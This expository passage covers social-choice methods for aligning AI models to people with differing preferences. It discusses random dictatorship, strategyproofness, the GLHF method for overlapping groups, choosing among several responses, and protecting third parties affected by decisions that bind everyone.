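Random dictatorship draws one person by lot and chooses what that person likes best. Members of groups A and B each accept a range of bluntness, not a single favourite, so the rule needs a way to handle ties. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) describes the best-known one, random serial dictatorship, which puts people in a random order and lets each in turn narrow down the options left by those before them. If a member of A comes first, 0 to 3 remains, and the first member of B then picks 3. If a member of B comes first, the result is 8. The setting is therefore 3 with probability 80% and 8 with probability 20%.

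Nobody gains by misreporting if the odds of being drawn don't depend on what people report. In the simple version, a report matters only if its author is drawn, and the trainer then carries it out exactly, so asking for anything other than one's real favourite can only make the result worse for that person. Exaggerating doesn't help because the trainer doesn't average the reports. A member of B who prefers 8 but claims to accept only 12 gets 12 when drawn.

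If people must have no incentive to misreport their preferences, there are few other rules to choose from. Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that, of the strategyproof lotteries described earlier, only random dictatorships always pick a unanimous favourite when there are three or more options. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) restates this result.

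Developers may already be running something close to a lottery over annotators. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a model from pooled training gives everyone the same expected welfare as drawing an annotator for each query and copying that annotator's choice, if the training queries match those in use. This is a random dictatorship if annotators always choose what they prefer and each has the same share of the labels on every query. If their choices are noisy, an annotator can gain by answering more decisively than they feel. The result applies to a model that reproduces the annotators' choice probabilities. Optimising hard against the fitted reward would break the equivalence, because it magnifies one response's small lead over another.

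In the example with warm and detailed replies, the draw makes the model warm 80% of the time. Average welfare is 0.74, 18% below the maximum of 0.9, and B's welfare is −0.7. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated this type of loss for four sets of human choices. A majority lead of 66 points means people split 83% to 17% on an average choice. The last column shows how often each person's fitted preferences predicted choices the researchers had held back.

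| Choices | Average welfare lost | Average majority lead | Prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which patient gets a kidney | 15.7% | 66 points | 87.8% |
| Language-model responses | 26.0% | 60 points | 74.5% |
| Who gets donated food | 31.0% | 52 points | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 41 points | 60.1% |

The loss grows as people disagree more, which makes sense because the draw more often picks someone most others disagree with. The figure for trolley problems is the least reliable because the fitted preferences did little better than guessing, and errors in them can look like disagreement. The food data came from only 19 people.

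Much larger losses are possible. Suppose each member of A gains 1 point from a warm reply and each member of B loses 20. A blunt reply is far better on average, but the draw produces a warm one 80% of the time, which is worse on average than choosing between the two replies by coin flip. Random dictatorship cannot guarantee any fixed share of the best average welfare, because the draw ignores how strongly people feel.

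Another objection is that a fair lottery can still produce a bad outcome. If the trainer draws once and deploys the result, everybody gets either 3 or 8, never the expected 5.5. Drawing again for each conversation gives the same expected welfare. Luck then evens out over many small matters, but not for someone who asks one urgent medical question and gets a reply suited to a stranger's preferences. And if one user in a thousand wants the assistant to be cruel, a service with a billion conversations a day would be cruel in a million of them.

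A trainer can prevent the worst of this by ruling out some responses before collecting any reports. The draw is still strategyproof, because each person picks a favourite from a menu that nobody's report affects. If the trainer instead ruled out responses using floors calculated from the reports, people would again have an incentive to lie.

### One policy for many overlapping groups

Both rules so far choose one policy for everybody. A service whose users have accounts can do better by giving different people different replies. Brodkey and colleagues study how to do this when groups overlap. Training a separate policy for each group works when the groups have no members in common, but someone who belongs to two groups can get only one reply. Training a policy for every combination of groups would leave few comparisons for each policy.

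Their method, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), keeps a lottery over responses and a weight for each group. For each user in training, it works as follows:

1. Mix the lotteries of the user's groups, giving more influence to groups with higher weights.
2. Draw one response from the mix and another at random, and ask which the user prefers.
3. In each of the user's groups, shift the lottery towards the winner and away from the loser, staying within a KL limit. Raise the group's weight if its own lottery would have done better than the mix.
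4. Save the current state, so that the final policy can average over all rounds.

A new user then gets the average of the lotteries that the saved versions assign to someone with the same memberships.

The guarantee holds for every listed group at once. If a group's members compare the policy's responses with those of any fixed lottery within the KL limit, the share of comparisons the lottery wins exceeds the share it loses by at most a small error. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of group members in the training data. It grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, so adding more groups has little effect.

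The constants in the error bound are large, however. With 95% confidence and the settings of the coffee experiment described below, the bound is about 0.85 for the whole population and exceeds 1, the largest possible margin, for the smallest group. A group would need about 190,000 members for its bound to fall to 0.1. The theorem explains why the method should work with plenty of data, but experiments are needed to test whether it works with little data.

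If choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the guarantee also limits each group's distortion, which is the best welfare the group could attain divided by the welfare it gets. With enough data, each group's limit equals the best limit possible for a whole population, and it approaches 1 for a group whose members share a favourite response. Each group's result is compared only with that group's own best lottery, so the trainer does not have to decide which group is worst off, as they would with group-robust preference optimisation.

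Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on 3,369 people who had each rated four coffees. They treated the ratings as utilities and simulated one comparison per person from them. The six groups were everyone, people aged 45 and over, women, people who knew little about coffee, parents and people who worked from home. A second experiment used ratings by Claude Haiku 4.5, which played sixteen personas and scored six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" The table gives the average distortion of the worst-served group, where a distortion of 1 would match that group's best fixed lottery.

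| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with all the groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with everyone as one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

GLHF gave the worst-served coffee group about 93% of the welfare of its best lottery, compared with about 78% for Nash learning. The most important result is in the second row, where the same algorithm runs without the group information and loses nearly all of this advantage.

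The coffee result is harder to interpret because handing out the four coffees at random (last row) did almost as well as GLHF and better than either method that learned one lottery for everyone. The KL limit probably contributed by keeping even the best lotteries fairly close to random, since none could serve one coffee more than about 73% of the time. Random choice did badly on the sky question, where two of the six answers were wrong.

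The researchers call both studies exploratory. They deliberately included groups whose tastes differed from the population's, which favours a method that uses groups, and they chose the groups after looking at the coffee data. They did not train a language model in either study.

Good results for every group don't guarantee equally good results for the whole population. Suppose there are three equally common types of user who all want the same response, and the policy gives it only to the second type. One group contains the first and second types, and another contains the second and third. Half of each group gets what it wants, but only a third of the population does, because the second type counts in both groups. Listing the whole population as an extra group fixes this, but it doesn't protect other unlisted combinations of groups.

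### Letting users choose

A trainer who doesn't know which groups a user belongs to can offer several responses and let the user pick. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, ask how often a random user will find at least one of k responses as good as whatever a rival model gives. The best rate any model can guarantee is k/(k + 1), which is 50% with one response, 75% with three and 90% with nine.

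The argument that a model can reach this rate uses a game in which k + 1 copies of it compete to produce the response the user likes best. By symmetry, each copy wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. At an equilibrium, no other policy could replace one copy and win more often, so a rival beats the remaining k copies at most 1/(k + 1) of the time.

Extra responses help only if they differ. Suppose 80% of users prefer a warm reply and 20% a blunt one. A model that always gives the warm reply serves 80% of users well, whether it offers one response or nine. If it gives a blunt reply 20% of the time, a set of three responses includes a blunt one 49% of the time, and a set of nine does 87% of the time. Cai and Zheng show that Nash learning can have this weakness, because it settles on the majority's favourite. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a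 similar problem, in which training on one fixed weighting discards responses that would have been best under another.

Cai and Zheng did not run experiments with language models. They also assume that the user, or a program acting for the user, picks the right response. Few people want to read nine replies to every question. When the disagreement is as simple as warm versus blunt, a developer could satisfy everyone by offering one response of each kind.

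Users can also choose between companies. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who consults several medical models, each of which favours its sponsor's drugs. None of the models shares the doctor's aims, but averaging them cancels out their biases. The paper proves that if some weighted combination of the providers' aims comes close to the user's, competition can serve the user about as well as a perfectly aligned model would. This result does not protect a group that every provider neglects in the same way, because no combination of the providers' aims comes close to the group's.

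### Decisions that bind everyone

All of these methods for separate replies work because one person's reply need not affect anyone else. In the bluntness example, the assistant can use 3 for group A and 8 for group B, so both violations are zero. But a kidney can go to only one patient, and a hospital that ranks patients by one rule can't also rank them by another. Likewise, a charity can send a van of food to only one place at a time, and a driverless car can swerve only one way. For decisions like these, the trainer still has to choose a compromise, a floor or a lottery.

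Responses can also affect people who never see them. Brodkey and colleagues, like Cai and Zheng, count only the welfare that users get from their own responses. By that measure, an assistant that writes excellent fraudulent emails for a group of fraudsters serves the group well. Offering more responses would increase the harm, since the user would pick the most convincing email. Protecting the victims requires counting them as a group with its own floor, even though they supply no comparisons.

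Some demands are about how the assistant treats other people. Suppose group B wants a warning on all medical advice, whoever asks for it, and group A wants no warnings. Giving each group the replies it likes leaves B's demand unmet in every medical conversation with a member of A. Counting all such demands can let one group's taste control what another group reads, but ignoring them all dismisses objections based on real harm. A workable test is whether the reply could injure somebody. If a missing warning could lead a patient to take a dangerous dose, the trainer can set a minimum safety standard, and the case for it doesn't depend on how many members of B object.
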